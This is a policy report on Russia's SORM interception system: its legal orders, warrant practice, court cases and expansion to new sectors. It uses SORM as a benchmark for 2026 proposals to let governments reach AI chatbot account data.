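# Russia's SORM Surveillance System and Government Monitoring of AI Accounts: What Is Lost When Providers Are Shut Out

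## What is SORM, and why compare it with the monitoring of AI accounts?

SORM, a Russian acronym usually translated as System for Operative Investigative Activities, is the system through which Russia's security services intercept telephone calls, messages and internet traffic. Russian law requires telephone and internet companies to install interception equipment in their networks, and the Federal Security Service (FSB), the main successor to the Soviet KGB, controls that equipment from its own premises. *Russia's surveillance expansion isn't really about telecoms anymore*, an article by the Russian news outlet Meduza, describes the installation as a server with a dedicated line to FSB equipment. An FSB officer normally needs a judge's permission before listening to anyone, but the telephone company cannot check whether the officer has it and does not learn whose calls the officer is listening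 to.

Companies that run AI chatbots hold a newer kind of record, which is what millions of people have typed to them, often in private and at length. Proposals made in 2026 would require these companies to report certain users to the authorities or to build in access for the authorities. Any such law has to define the company's role between the state and the user. Under SORM, the company pays for the equipment and houses it, but has no other role in the surveillance.

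A phone call can illustrate four terms used throughout this report. Interception means obtaining a communication while it passes between the people taking part, usually without their knowledge, as when a police officer listens in while a man phones his brother. A warrant is a judge's decision to allow interception. For example, a judge might permit two months of listening after the officer explains why the brothers' calls matter to a burglary case. Content is what the brothers say to each other. Metadata is other information about the call, such as which number called which, that the call began at 23:40 and lasted six minutes, and that the caller was near the railway station.

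The Russian technical rules for mobile networks make the same distinction. *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), a European Court of Human Rights case that a St Petersburg publisher brought over the interception of mobile calls, describes two modes of operation. "Total interception" captures content and metadata in real time, while "statistical monitoring" captures only metadata. The second mode is more intrusive than its name suggests. Timofei Dubrovskikh, a researcher at the digital rights group RKS Global, told the cybersecurity news site The Record, for *Russia upgrades rules for its digital spy system*, that SORM is useful mainly for linking phone numbers, SIM cards, devices, accounts and locations into a profile of a person, more than for reading what the person wrote.

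### From a KGB laboratory to the internet

The KGB developed the technique in the 1980s at its research institute in Kuchino, outside Moscow. The engineers wanted to replace a system limited mostly by labour and bad cable. According to Agentura.ru, a Russian website that investigates the security services, Moscow's telephone exchanges were mismatched, some dating from the 1930s, and the KGB could not physically connect every line to a central listening post. It ran 164 control points around the city instead. Its Moscow department had 900 staff but could monitor no more than 300 lines at a time, and a typist needed seven hours to transcribe one hour of tape. The KGB's own wiretapping order, from 1979, contained only one restriction, a ban on tapping Communist Party functionaries.

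The Soviet Union ended before the new system was working. Installation began on analogue telephone lines in 1992, under an order from the Communications Ministry, and an instruction in November 1994 approved technical requirements for electronic exchanges. *A market of black boxes* (Ermoshina, Loveluck and Musiani, 2021), a study of the Russian companies that sell and install this equipment, dates the first generation, SORM-1, to 1995, but the date depends on what one counts as the start. In 1995 Russia also passed the law that requires court approval for interception.

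In the early 1990s, dissidents and journalists kept asking Andrei Bykov, deputy director of the security service, how the KGB had spied on its own citizens. Bykov was an engineer who had run the KGB's technical directorate. According to Agentura.ru, he responded by proposing that an outside body approve each wiretap. He first favoured the prosecutor's office, but the 1995 law gave the task to judges. The service kept the Kuchino design, which gave it complete access to the line without anyone's help. Officers would now need a warrant, but they would not show it to the operator. Most later criticism of SORM starts from the fact that the system works just as well without a warrant.

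SORM-2, the extension of SORM to the internet, became public before it was official. In June 1998 the Russian cryptography specialist Otstavnov posted *SORM* (1998), which included an English translation of two leaked drafts by the FSB and the State Communications Committee. The drafts required internet providers to let a distant control centre read everything a chosen subscriber sent or received. Otstavnov objected that nothing in them would ensure that officers had obtained a warrant first.

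Accounts differ on when these rules took effect. Statewatch's *Russia* (2000) dates the government's authorisation of SORM-2 to January 2000. A newspaper report that McCullagh (1999) relayed to a mailing list in *KGB successor reads Russian Internet traffic, from Moscow Times* gives July 1998, and Ermoshina and colleagues also give 1998. The earlier date is better, because by the time the newspaper report appeared in December 1999, a human rights campaigner in St Petersburg already suspected that every provider had at least begun installing the equipment, at an estimated cost of $10,000 to $30,000 each. The legal position took far longer to settle. Ermoshina and colleagues quote a remark that legalising SORM-2 took ten years, during which providers argued in court that the equipment had no certificate.

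The next stage, SORM-3, added the collection and long-term storage of metadata and multimedia files from 2014. In 2016 parliament passed the "Yarovaya laws", named after the legislator Irina Yarovaya, which oblige companies to keep their customers' communications in case the security services want them. The European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that follows media law, gives the original retention periods as six months for content, three years for telephone operators' metadata and one year for internet services' metadata. Ermoshina and colleagues report that an amendment of April 2018 cut the period for content to 30 days, to grow by 15 per cent a year. With stored data, unlike a live wiretap, an investigator can look back at what someone did before anyone suspected them.

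Russian vendors also sell the equipment abroad. Recorded Future's *Tracking Deployment of Russian Surveillance Technologies in Central Asia and Latin America* (2025) concluded that Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan, Cuba and Nicaragua almost certainly base their digital surveillance on SORM. Inside Russia, the obligation has spread beyond telecoms companies. It covers messaging apps and social networks as "organisers of information dissemination", a legal category for online services that must store user data and give the security services access. The Moscow Times' *Russia's FSB Orders Banks to Install Surveillance Systems by 2027* (2025) reports that the FSB has applied the same label to banks, because their apps let customers exchange messages, and has told them to install SORM by 2027.

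### Russia's attempt to include AI services

AI companies were nearly added to the list. In March 2026 the Ministry of Digital Development published a draft AI law. According to *Draft Law on AI Technology Regulation*, by the law firm Lidings, the owner of any AI service with a daily Russian audience of more than 500,000 would have had to meet the requirements for organisers of information dissemination. *Chronicle of the Persecution of Scientists No. 32* (2026), from T-invariant, an outlet that covers Russian science, says these services would therefore have had to install SORM and give the security services direct access to user data.

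Businesses heavily criticized the bill, and by the end of April the government had agreed to remove the requirement. T-invariant warned that month that FSB by-laws might still restore it. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, adopted an amended text on 8 July. *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by another law firm, Denuo, describes the text as a framework that mainly offers incentives to developers.

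Even without an AI law, the FSB demanded round-the-clock access to Alisa, the voice assistant of the Russian technology company Yandex, and in June 2025 a Moscow court fined Yandex 10,000 rubles for refusing. Rights lawyers called the demand the first publicly known attempt of its kind, according to The Moscow Times' *FSB Seeks 24/7 Access to Yandex Smart Home System* (2025), and an information security specialist observed that paying small fines costs a company less than sharing the data. Russian companies do sometimes refuse, but they can do so only while the FSB needs their cooperation, and installed SORM equipment removes that need.

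No known proposal outside Russia copies SORM or cites it as a model. SORM is still a useful comparison because it is unusually well documented, in published orders and a long court judgment, so readers can compare a proposed AI law with it feature by feature.

### What an AI account contains

When a user registers a profile with an AI company, the service keeps a history of the prompts and replies. T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt* points out that in Russia, where law enforcement has access to the servers of companies such as Yandex and Sber, these records alone are enough for the authorities to hold a person responsible for a question. It adds that people there already avoid subjects they consider risky.

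Users also upload files, such as a tenancy contract, a spreadsheet or a photograph of a rash. Some assistants have a memory, a set of notes about the user kept from one conversation to the next, which may include a job, an illness or the names of children. Companies keep business records such as an email address, payment details, IP addresses and the type of device. They also screen conversations for misuse, so an account may carry safety flags, which a program or an employee attaches to conversations that seem to concern subjects such as violence or self-harm.

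Prompts, replies and uploads are content, and login times and device details are metadata. Memories and safety flags fit neither label well. A memory summarizes content, and the user may never have read the summary. A flag is the company's judgment about a person, and it may be wrong. An authority that obtains the whole account gets that judgment too, whereas a telephone operator's call records contain nothing like it.

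Suppose a woman calls a cancer clinic twice in one week. Her call record shows the number, the times and the length of each call, and an investigator has to guess the rest. Her chatbot history may hold the diagnosis, the scan, her questions about survival rates and three drafts of a letter to her employer. Encryption helps her less here than it would in a messaging app. Two people can encrypt their messages so that the company carrying them cannot read them, and Wilde (2023) notes in *Can Russia's SORM Weather the Sanctions Storm?* that this complicated Russian monitoring. A chatbot company normally needs the text in readable form because its model must process the words to answer.

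A call record shows whom a person knows, which a chatbot history often does not. A prompt is also poor evidence of intention, since people use chatbots to write crime novels, to test how the chatbot will respond, and to ask questions on behalf of friends. Although an AI account can reveal far more than a call record, it can also be far more misleading, which matters a good deal when a law requires someone to identify dangerous users.

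### Three ways for a state to learn what a user did

A state can ask the provider for the data, it can require the provider to report, or it can take the data itself.

Agencies in the United States and Western Europe usually ask the operator for the communications they want. Privacy International's *Lawful interception* describes how the agency seeks authorisation from a court and presents an order to the operator, which carries out the interception and hands over the result. Someone at the company has to read the order and may notice that it names the wrong account or demands ten years of messages when the case concerns a week. The company's lawyers may then contest it.

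Under a duty to report, a company must tell the authorities, without being asked, about any user or conversation that meets a threshold set by law, such as a credible threat to someone's life. A report that no law requires is called a voluntary referral. Legislators took up the idea of a duty to report for AI companies in 2026, after the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada. The company sees everything and decides what to send. But it has to scan many conversations that don't meet the threshold to find the few that do, and an employee who mistakes a short story for a real threat may cause the police to visit its author.

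Under SORM, the Russian authorities collect data themselves, so the provider handles no request and doesn't select what they receive. The European Court of Human Rights found that the Russian rules give the authorities direct access to all mobile-telephone communications and related metadata.

SORM and a duty to report are nearly opposites in what the provider knows. A company under a duty to report knows exactly what the authorities received from it, because it sent the material, while a Russian operator does not know whether the FSB took anything at all. The two differ less in other respects. A company can report a user before any judge has considered the matter, and the user may never hear of the report.

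Some proposals would instead use a capability order, which requires a company to build and maintain the technical means of access. Such an order can be combined with either of the other methods, and which one it is depends on who controls the equipment, not on what the statute calls it. The state is still asking if the company's staff operate the equipment when a warrant arrives, but it is taking if the controls are in a government building.

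The comparison with SORM therefore depends on which checks each arrangement keeps: whether a judge decides before the data is transferred, whether anyone outside the security service sees that decision, whether the company can refuse, whether a record remains for an inspector to read, and whether the person concerned ever finds out.

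## What happens during a SORM interception, and what can the operator see?

Suppose an officer in St Petersburg is investigating a series of burglaries and wants to hear a suspect's phone calls. The Operational-Search Activities Act of 1995 requires him to get a judge's permission. Separate orders from the communications ministry govern the equipment that delivers the calls to him. The European Court of Human Rights summarised both sets of rules in the *Zakharov* judgment.

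### How the officer gets permission

The head of the officer's agency sends a reasoned request to a court, where a single judge must examine it immediately. The suspected offence must be of at least "medium severity", which covers deliberate crimes with a maximum sentence of between three and five years. The officer may also ask to listen to someone who is not a suspect but may have information about the offence, such as the suspect's brother. Threats to Russia's national, military, economic or ecological security are also grounds for such operations.

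The judge may ask for supporting material, but the agency can withhold anything about informers, undercover agents or how it organises its operations. A judge who approves the interception gives reasons and sets a time limit, normally six months at most, and must examine the materials afresh before extending it. The agency then keeps the decision and the supporting papers, which by law nobody else may hold.

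The statute lets officers start intercepting before a judge approves if there is an immediate danger of a serious crime or the agency has information about a threat to security. They must inform a judge within 24 hours of starting, and they must stop after 48 hours if no judge has approved.

An investigator with an open criminal case can instead use the Code of Criminal Procedure, which is somewhat stricter. A prosecutor must approve the request, which has to identify the case, the person, the grounds and the duration, and the judge has 24 hours to decide. The investigator then sends the decision to the agency that will listen, and the operator still receives nothing.

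Russian operators do see some court decisions when investigators request metadata. Since July 2010, an investigator who wants only the records of someone's connections has been able to send the operator a copy of the judge's decision, and the operator then supplies the records at least once a week. Operators do not see the decision behind an interception that officers carry out through SORM.

The person listening to an interception may not work for the agency that requested it. A 1995 presidential decree made the FSB responsible for interception on behalf of all law-enforcement agencies, with the Interior Ministry responsible where the FSB lacks the equipment. Privacy International counts eight agencies with the power to run such operations. At first the other agencies used SORM through the FSB's control posts, but from about 2000 the Interior Ministry, the prison service and the anti-drug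 agency developed their own systems.

### From the command to the recording

The officer works at a control post on the security service's premises, called the remote terminal. A cable connects it to the equipment at the operator's exchange or network node. According to Agentura.ru, the FSB's research institute developed the equipment for the FSB's buildings, while institutes under the communications ministry wrote the standards for the equipment that operators install.

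Order no. 70, which the ministry's predecessor issued in April 1999, contains the technical requirements for mobile networks. When the equipment is ready, the operator gives the remote terminal a password with full access to the equipment. The remote terminal then changes the password, so the operator no longer knows the password to a machine it houses and powers in its own network.

Once the judge agrees, the officer at the remote terminal adds the suspect's number to a database of targets and sends a command. The equipment must be able to start intercepting within thirty seconds. Nobody at the telephone company receives a request, looks up the number or connects a line. From the same terminal, the officer can break into a call already under way, interrupt the interception, end it, or ask for details about a subscriber.

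The officer can choose total interception or statistical monitoring. Under total interception, if the suspect phones his brother at 23:40, the terminal shows the number as he dials it, when the call connects and where he is, and the officer hears both men speak. The equipment must continue the interception if the suspect adds a third person, forwards the call to another number, or moves from one operator's network to another's during the call. The text of his SMS messages appears automatically. Under statistical monitoring, the officer sees only the number called, the start and end times, any extra services such as call forwarding, and the suspect's location and connection status. This data also arrives in real time, so officers can use it to track a person's movements around a city without listening to his calls.

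The ministry's later Order no. 6, *Об утверждении Требований к сетям электросвязи для проведения оперативно-разыскных мероприятий* (Министерство информационных технологий и связи, 2008), sets general requirements for networks. The operator must pass traffic on in the form in which it arrives from the user's device, after removing any encoding the operator itself has added. Messages that an app has encrypted on the users' phones therefore reach the officer still encrypted.

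Order no. 73 of 2010 requires the equipment to give the agency access to all data passing through the network and to let it select which data to send to the terminal. When an operator carries out an interception itself, it isolates one customer's line and hands over what that line carries. With SORM, the equipment can reach every customer's line, and the officer selects the data.

The agency keeps the recording, and by law must seal it and store it where unauthorised people cannot hear or copy it. If the person has not been charged, the agency must destroy the recording after six months. Three months before destroying it, the agency must notify the judge who approved the interception.

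### What the operator's staff can see

The operator's engineers know where the SORM equipment is, which cable leads to the FSB, and which of the company's customer databases they have connected to the equipment, but they don't know whether anyone is using it at a given moment, or against whom.

Order no. 70 requires the equipment to protect intercepted data from unauthorised access, specifically including access by the operator's employees. Order no. 6 extends this protection to information about past interceptions. Order no. 70 also prohibits the equipment from logging information about the people under interception or about the transmission of data to the remote terminal.

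Most computer systems keep a log of who did what and when. If the equipment logged that someone at the terminal began intercepting a certain number at 14:05 on 3 March, an inspector could compare that entry with the court decisions and look for interceptions without a matching decision. The ban prevents this check at the operator's end. The agency may keep its own registration logs, and prosecutors can ask for them, but they are then relying on a record made by the people they are inspecting.

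Keeping interceptions secret from the operator has some justification. An engineer could warn a friend that the police were listening, and a list of targets would be valuable to criminals and foreign spies. These risks justify keeping the log away from the engineers, but not doing without a log. The equipment could write an encrypted record that only a court or an inspector could open, and the company's staff would learn no more than they do now.

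In some cases the separation is physical. If an operator uses network equipment for which no SORM requirements exist, Order no. 6 obliges it to give the agency a room on request. The agency decides how many lines run into the room and must approve any other equipment there. The operator's staff may not enter without permission from the agency's representative.

Two court orders suggest that officers with such a system can intercept calls months before a judge authorises it. Roman Zakharov, the publisher who brought the European case, had tried to use the orders as evidence in St Petersburg. The first, signed on 8 October 2002, authorised the interception of several people's mobile calls during four periods in 2001, the last of which had ended almost a year earlier. The second, dated 18 July 2003, covered the calls of a Mr E. from 11 April, more than three months earlier. The urgent procedure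 would have allowed only 48 hours of interception without a judge's authorisation.

The Russian courts refused to consider these documents because they concerned other people. Zakharov argued that they proved unauthorised interception was routine, but two orders are not enough to prove that. Still, they are hard to read as anything but approval for listening that had already taken place. The operators would have had no way of noticing, since interceptions look the same to them with or without a warrant.

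### New logs of the operator's own staff

The ministry has recently required much more logging inside SORM, though of a different kind. *Даже Большому брату нужен надзиратель. Минцифры усиливает контроль над СОРМ* (Antipov, 2026), a report on the Russian news site SecurityLab, describes Order no. 1127 of 27 November 2026, which takes effect on 1 March 2027. Operators will have to log 14 categories of security events inside the equipment and send them to the security services' console. These include starting programs, changing settings, restarting servers, altering logs, managing user accounts and physically opening the equipment. The console will be able to collect up to 10,000 events in one request.

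Operators must process these logs for at least 12 months and protect them from deletion. Only the manufacturer may install software, and nobody may connect the system to the open internet. The ministry's concern is sensible, because a system that can access every subscriber's calls is an obvious target for hackers and dishonest employees.

The order also shows that logging inside SORM is technically feasible. If an administrator at the telephone company opens a command line on the equipment, the services get a protected record of it. The events Antipov lists involve tampering and faults, not whose calls an officer chose to hear. The records also go to the services themselves, so an outside inspector has nothing new to read.

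### The rule about showing the warrant

Many descriptions of SORM rely on paragraph 2.6 of the ministry's Order no. 130, which has not been law since 2000. The order, issued on 25 July of that year, covered how operators were to install the equipment. Under paragraph 2.6, the security services did not have to tell operators about interceptions or provide them with the court decisions. The preceding paragraph made operators responsible for ensuring that interception took place only under a court order, so they had to ensure that an order existed without having the right to see it.

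Pavel Neptunskiy challenged the order in the Supreme Court. Boudarina (2000) reports in *The Supreme Court of Russian Federation Partially Cancels the Decree on SORM* that he argued neither operators nor supervisory bodies could check who was under surveillance or how much of it the services were doing. The ministry's lawyers replied that the officers who conduct the surveillance are responsible for it.

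On 25 September 2000 the court ruled for Neptunskiy on this point and found paragraph 2.6 unlawful. Operators had their own statutory duty to protect the privacy of calls, and the officers' responsibility did not release them from it. The ministry deleted the paragraph a month later, within three months of the order. *Internet Control Decree* (Sklyarova, 2000) had correctly reported that operators were not entitled to a copy of the warrant, but that statement rested on the rule that was deleted. Any source that cites paragraph 2.6 as current law today is out of date.

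Neptunskiy also objected that Order no. 130 made operators follow Order no. 70, which had never appeared in an official publication open to everyone. The court rejected this objection, accepting the ministry's view that Order no. 70 was merely technical, so printing it in a trade magazine was enough. But Order no. 70 contains the logging ban and the requirement to keep operators' staff away from the data, and both affect people's rights at least as much as paragraph 2.6 did.

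The classification also made the rules hard to find. Civilian Control, a non-governmental organisation, had asked the Prosecutor General's Office to inspect the ministry's orders. In February 2007 an official from the office telephoned the organisation to request copies of the attachments to Order no. 70, which the office had been unable to get from the ministry. In April the office declined to carry out the inspection.

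The victory over paragraph 2.6 changed little in practice. Civilian Control asked the ministry what the repeal meant, and the ministry answered in August 2006 that operators still did not have to be told about an interception or given a copy of the judge's decision. This is logically defensible, since repealing permission not to tell operators does not create a duty to tell them. But it left operators in the position the Supreme Court had objected to, where they had to protect their customers' calls but could not check whether anyone had permission to listen.

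Such a duty would have required a new law, and there was one attempt to create it. On 31 March 2008 the Moscow City Council discussed an amendment to the federal Communications Act that would have required agencies to show operators a court authorisation when asking for information about subscribers. FSB and Interior Ministry representatives told the meeting that operators could not see court decisions on interception because they were classified. The proposal was later rejected.

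The officials' objection was weaker than it sounded, because Russian law allows the authority that classified a document to disclose it to an organisation with a special licence or a person with security clearance. An operator could have appointed one cleared employee to read the decisions. Two years later parliament introduced the metadata procedure, in which investigators send operators a copy of the judge's decision, so lawmakers evidently did not consider all such documents too secret for operators to see.

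In 2026, therefore, no known rule requires the services to show an operator the warrant for a SORM interception, and under the 1995 statute only the agency holds the document. The operator is in much the same position as under paragraph 2.6. The legal difference still matters to anyone who wants to change the system, because striking out a bad clause has already been tried.

### Which orders apply in 2026

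| Order | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No. 70, April 1999 | Remote terminal, thirty-second start, ban on logging targets | Current when the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2015 |
| No. 130, July 2000 | Installation; paragraph 2.6 on warrants | Paragraph 2.6 deleted October 2000; whole order repealed January 2008 |
| No. 6, January 2008 | General requirements for networks; exclusion of operators' staff | Replaced no. 130; still on the ministry's website in 2020 |
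| No. 73, May 2010 | Access to all traffic, with selection from the terminal | Current in 2015 |
| No. 1127, November 2026 | Security logs and protection of the equipment | Takes effect 1 March 2027 |

The ministry keeps adding to these orders. Meduza's *Russia’s digital ministry expands the list of user data* (2026) describes an order, published in May, that lists the customer details officers must be able to search for through SORM. Meduza also found that the ministry reused its 2023 specifications for web hosting companies, almost unchanged, in its rules for organisations that own internal communications networks.

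The basic arrangement was still in place in April 2026, when Agentura.ru described equipment at the operator, a control point at the FSB and warrants that officers do not show. Some clauses of Order no. 70 may have changed, however. The thirty-second limit and the ban on logging targets were in force in 2015, but a newer technical order may since have replaced either one.

### Who pays, and what refusal costs

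Order no. 130 required operators to install the equipment at their own expense, whoever owned the company. The FSB's regional departments decide the installation plan for each operator, and its central technical department does so for companies that work in several regions. Operators do not write the specification for the equipment they buy, and the FSB, which will use the equipment, has to approve the installation schedule.

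Since nobody asks an operator for individual interceptions, it can resist only by not installing the equipment, or by installing it late or badly. The security services can detect this by sending test queries from their console, according to Моисеев (2026), *Штрафы за отсутствие СОРМ*, an article by a sales director at the SORM manufacturer Special Technologies. If the equipment is installed but not connected to the console, the authorities treat it as missing. He says the most common mistake is to open a new data centre or extend the network to a new region without adding SORM there immediately. His company sells the equipment operators need to comply, but the test he describes is plausible. Operators have no similar way to check whether the services are obeying the law, though the services can test an operator's compliance at any time.

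According to Моисеев, before 2024 a company risked a fine of at most 300,000 to 500,000 roubles, and some operators deliberately put off installation. Fines now depend on revenue. *Железо куплено, а штраф всё равно пришёл* (Antipov, 2026) puts the fine for a first offence at 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the company's revenue from the relevant service, with a minimum of one million roubles. For a repeated offence, the fine is 1 to 3 per cent, with a minimum of ten million. Since 7 July 2026, an operator can also be fined three to five million roubles for certain breaches while the installation plan is still being drawn up.

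An operator with relevant revenue of ten billion roubles would be fined between 10 and 30 million roubles the first time and between 100 and 300 million the second. Моисеев gives percentages a hundred times lower, probably because he mistook fractions for percentages (0.001 of revenue is 0.1 per cent). Antipov, who cites the administrative code, gives the more reliable figures.

So far, courts have imposed fines at the bottom of the scale. *За нарушения по реализации СОРМ операторов штрафуют в большинстве случаев* (2026), an article in the business daily Kommersant, counted more than 100 cases against companies since August 2025, when tougher rules took effect. In the 70 cases where the amount was visible, courts imposed one million roubles in 38 and 500,000 in 32, a total of 54 million. Only two cases lapsed because the time limit had passed, and two more ended in a warning. The companies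 involved include VimpelCom and Rostelecom, two of the country's largest operators, for which a million roubles is a trivial sum.

A company that has bought the equipment can still be penalised if it does not complete the agreed plan, carry out the tests and document that the system is ready. In December 2025 a court upheld a fine of 500,000 roubles against an operator that was late putting its equipment into trial operation. The fine was fifty times what Yandex paid for refusing the FSB access to its voice assistant.

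A large operator has more to fear from losing its licence. A company can currently get one by presenting an agreed plan of the equipment it intends to install. *Правовое реагирование*, an Izvestia article (Кодачигов, 2026), reports a ministry proposal to require companies to install the equipment before they get a licence, and to let the authorities withdraw the licence without going to court if the operator breaks the rules. The ministry has also discussed resuming scheduled inspections, because the current moratorium makes it harder to find operators without SORM. In early December 2026 it was still drafting the licensing change.

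## What can the Russian services obtain without a warrant, and from which companies?

Since at least 2003, Russian law has required an FSB officer to get a warrant to find out whom someone called, when and from where, as well as to listen to the call. Descriptions of SORM often say that only listening requires a warrant. The mistake is understandable, because officers can search telephone records at any hour without showing the operator a judge's decision. Since 2014, Russia has extended SORM to companies that hold other kinds of records, such as deliveries and online orders, and the law may not require a warrant for some of that data.

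### What the law requires for call records

The Russian Constitution protects the privacy of letters, calls and other communications, and lets the state restrict it only with a court order. The Operational-Search Activities Act applies the same rule to anything officers do that limits this privacy. Neither text makes clear whether a list of calls is part of the communication. One could argue that only the conversation is private, and that the list is a business record the phone company keeps for billing.

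The Constitutional Court decided otherwise in decision no. 345-O of 2 October 2003. As the European Court of Human Rights summarised it in *Zakharov*, the decision was that the right to private telephone communications covers all data that telephone equipment transmits, stores or reveals, including a subscriber's incoming and outgoing connections. Officers need a judge's permission to monitor this data, just as they do for the conversation itself.

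Parliament followed the same principle in 2010 when it added Article 186.1 to the Code of Criminal Procedure. Under that article, operators do receive a copy of the judge's decision. Lawmakers would have had little reason to involve a judge if metadata needed no warrant.

Article 186.1 applies only once a criminal case has been opened. Before that, officers act under the 1995 statute. Decision 345-O binds them then too, but they do not have to send the operator a copy of any document.

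The decision probably leaves one gap. A subscriber's name, address and passport number come from the form he filled in at the shop, not from the telephone equipment, so the court's wording does not clearly cover them. An officer who already has a phone number may not need a judge's approval to find out whose it is.

### Order no. 538 and the Tele-Mag case

Government order no. 538 of August 2005 gives the services a much quicker way to get the same records. Paragraph 12 of its rules, which the Supreme Court of Russia (2018) quoted in a case brought by the company Tele-Mag, requires operators to keep an up-to-date database of their subscribers and the services they use, including a record that each call or message took place. Operators must store this information in Russia for three years and give the FSB round-the-clock remote access to it. The Interior Ministry gets the same access where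 it carries out interceptions itself.

Suppose the officer investigating the St Petersburg burglaries wants to know whom his suspect phoned last March. Under Article 186.1, a phone company employee reads the judge's decision before sending the list of calls. Under Order no. 538, an officer with remote access can search the database himself. The law requires a judge's decision in both cases, but the remote search works without one.

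Software could enforce the need for a warrant, for instance by blocking a search until a judge had approved it electronically, but no known Russian rule requires this. An officer who searches without a warrant commits an offence. When the European court ruled in 2015, an official who breached the privacy of communications faced up to four months in custody. But a prosecutor would first have to find out about the search, and the operator cannot say which searches were unlawful.

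Tele-Mag, a licensed data services provider, asked the Supreme Court to strike down part of paragraph 12. It could not build its own line to the FSB, so it was paying MTS, one of Russia's largest operators, to provide one. It objected to the cost and argued that no federal law provides for permanent access to operators' databases, and that the government therefore had no authority to require it by order. It also argued that giving the services customers' personal data around the clock, without a court decision or criminal case, broke the law on personal data.

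On 19 December 2018 the court rejected the whole claim. The Communications Act obliges operators to give records of calls and messages to the services in the cases that federal laws establish, and it lets the government set the procedure. The court found that the 1995 statute establishes those cases and normally requires a judge's decision. It reasoned that officers must obey that statute whenever they use the databases, so paragraph 12 does not permit them to use personal data unlawfully.

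This is a reasonable account of what the order permits, but it doesn't address the access that the order makes possible. The court also observed that no legal act limits the hours of access and that officers sometimes need to act at night. That explains why someone must be available at night, but an operator could have an on-call engineer read the court decision before releasing the records.

The judges also pointed out that lawmakers had given operators no power to check what the services do. In the *Neptunskiy* case of 2000, however, the same court had relied on operators' own duty to protect the privacy of calls.

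The judgment is also good evidence against the claim that the services can obtain metadata without a warrant. The court relied on the warrant requirement to defend the order against Tele-Mag, although it could have ruled that connection records fall outside that requirement.

### Messaging services and Telegram's keys

In May 2014 parliament amended the Information Act to create a category called "organisers of information dissemination". It covers anyone who runs a system or program for receiving, transmitting, delivering or processing internet users' electronic messages. Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, keeps a register of these services.

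The definition obviously covers messengers, email services and social networks, but it has turned out to be broader than that. The law firm BGP Litigation warns on its page *Intellectual Property and Technology* that a website may qualify even if its visitors can write only to the support desk. It lists banks, airlines, delivery services, clinics and online shops among the businesses at risk. A clinic that adds a chat window for booking appointments could therefore have to store patients' messages and pass them to the FSB.

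The Yarovaya laws of 2016 added requirements to store content for long periods and to give the FSB whatever it needs to decode users' messages. Wilde reports that the FSB and the ministry put the cost of SORM to the industry at more than 4.5 trillion rubles in 2017, while the Russian Union of Industrialists and Entrepreneurs estimated over three times as much. Both sides had an interest in their figures, but even the lower estimate implied costs that most small providers could not afford. By 2020, according to Wilde, the FSB was demanding remote access to all user data, with automatic decryption.

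The best-known dispute over decryption began in 2017, when the FSB ordered the messaging service Telegram to help it read the "secret chats" of six users. These chats use end-to-end encryption, so only the two phones have the keys and Telegram has no copy to hand over. To comply, Telegram would have had to change the app to weaken the encryption for everyone. It refused, a court fined it, and in 2018 the authorities tried to block the service. They cut off almost 16 million internet addresses, but most people could still use Telegram, and the authorities gave up in 2020.

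A Telegram user challenged the FSB's order at the European Court of Human Rights. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the court ruled unanimously that both the storage rules and the decryption requirement violated the right to private life. It held that legally requiring a provider to weaken encryption for all its users impairs the essence of that right. Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022. The court could still judge earlier events, but it had little prospect of making Russia change its rules.

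Wilde suggests that the authorities' later acceptance of Telegram points to some ability to decrypt its traffic. That is possible, but the failed block explains their change of policy just as well. The FSB would also have had less reason to demand the keys in 2017 if it could already read the chats.

### Companies that do not carry messages

Russia's 2019 "sovereign internet" law extended SORM requirements to organisations that run networks for their own use and hold their own block of internet addresses. Each network has an autonomous system number, which other networks use to route traffic to it. According to Meduza, the owners may include large technology companies, banks, data centres, universities and corporations such as Gazprom. Since amendments passed in 2023, they have had to keep records for three years.

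Besides who contacted whom, these records cover every action a user takes in the organisation's system, such as registering, logging in, placing an order or requesting information. They also include payments, location and the technical data that the user's device sends automatically. Hosting providers, which rent out servers for other people's websites, have had their own SORM specifications since 2023. A company that owns no network equipment may therefore use a hosting provider that has installed SORM.

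An order of October 2018 already included passport details, taxpayer numbers, bank accounts, login names and locations among the data that telecoms operators must pass to the services. In late May 2026 the newspaper Kommersant wrongly reported that a new ministry order had added these and other items. Many outlets repeated the story, including Meduza, which corrected it in June after checking the ministry's documents. The ministry could not have lengthened the list for network owners either, because a government decree, which a ministry cannot amend, had fixed it almost three years earlier.

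The new order gave network owners a technical procedure for sending the data, which they had lacked. Nothing changed for telephone subscribers, but the order did affect the customers of banks and the students of universities with their own networks, because those institutions could now carry out an obligation that had existed mainly on paper.

Freight forwarders, the firms that arrange transport for other companies' goods, are among the latest additions. The FSB explains the requirements in answers to forwarders' questions on the Transport Ministry's website. Every forwarder must take part, though small firms may share a system. Each must store its customers' details, logins and network addresses, as well as contracts, cargo movements and payments, for three years after the contract ends. The FSB has remote access around the clock and receives the data through an automated protocol, without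 the direct involvement of company staff.

When some forwarders asked whether connecting to GosLog, the state's logistics platform, would be enough, the FSB said no, because GosLog does not hold all the data that forwarders process. Employees who help install SORM may travel abroad but must not disclose how the company works with the FSB. If the FSB suspects that a forwarder is not complying, it can ask the transport inspectorate to inspect it, and the inspectors do not need a prosecutor's approval.

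Meduza suggests that the rules for freight forwarders may be a response to the October 2022 bombing of the Crimean Bridge, for which Ukrainian intelligence used a chain of intermediaries who said they knew nothing of the plan. That would explain the FSB's interest in freight, but not why it needs standing access to records of every shipment forwarders arrange when it could ask for the records of a suspicious one.

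The warrant rules also differ for some of the data these companies hold. The 1995 statute requires a judge's approval for measures that limit the privacy of communications or of the home. Looking up a shipping contract does neither, so an officer probably needs no warrant to find out who sent a pallet to Rostov. The same is probably true of many of the orders and payments that network owners must store. The Constitution protects private life more generally, but it does not require a court order to restrict that broader right. The common claim that metadata needs no warrant is wrong about phone calls but probably right about much of what the FSB can now search.

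### Copies of whole databases

Since 1 April 2026, an amendment to the law on the FSB has entitled the agency's offices to receive free copies of any organisation's databases, or parts of them, if these contain information the FSB needs for its duties. This applies even to organisations that have never had to install SORM. Databases that the services already reach through SORM equipment are exempt.

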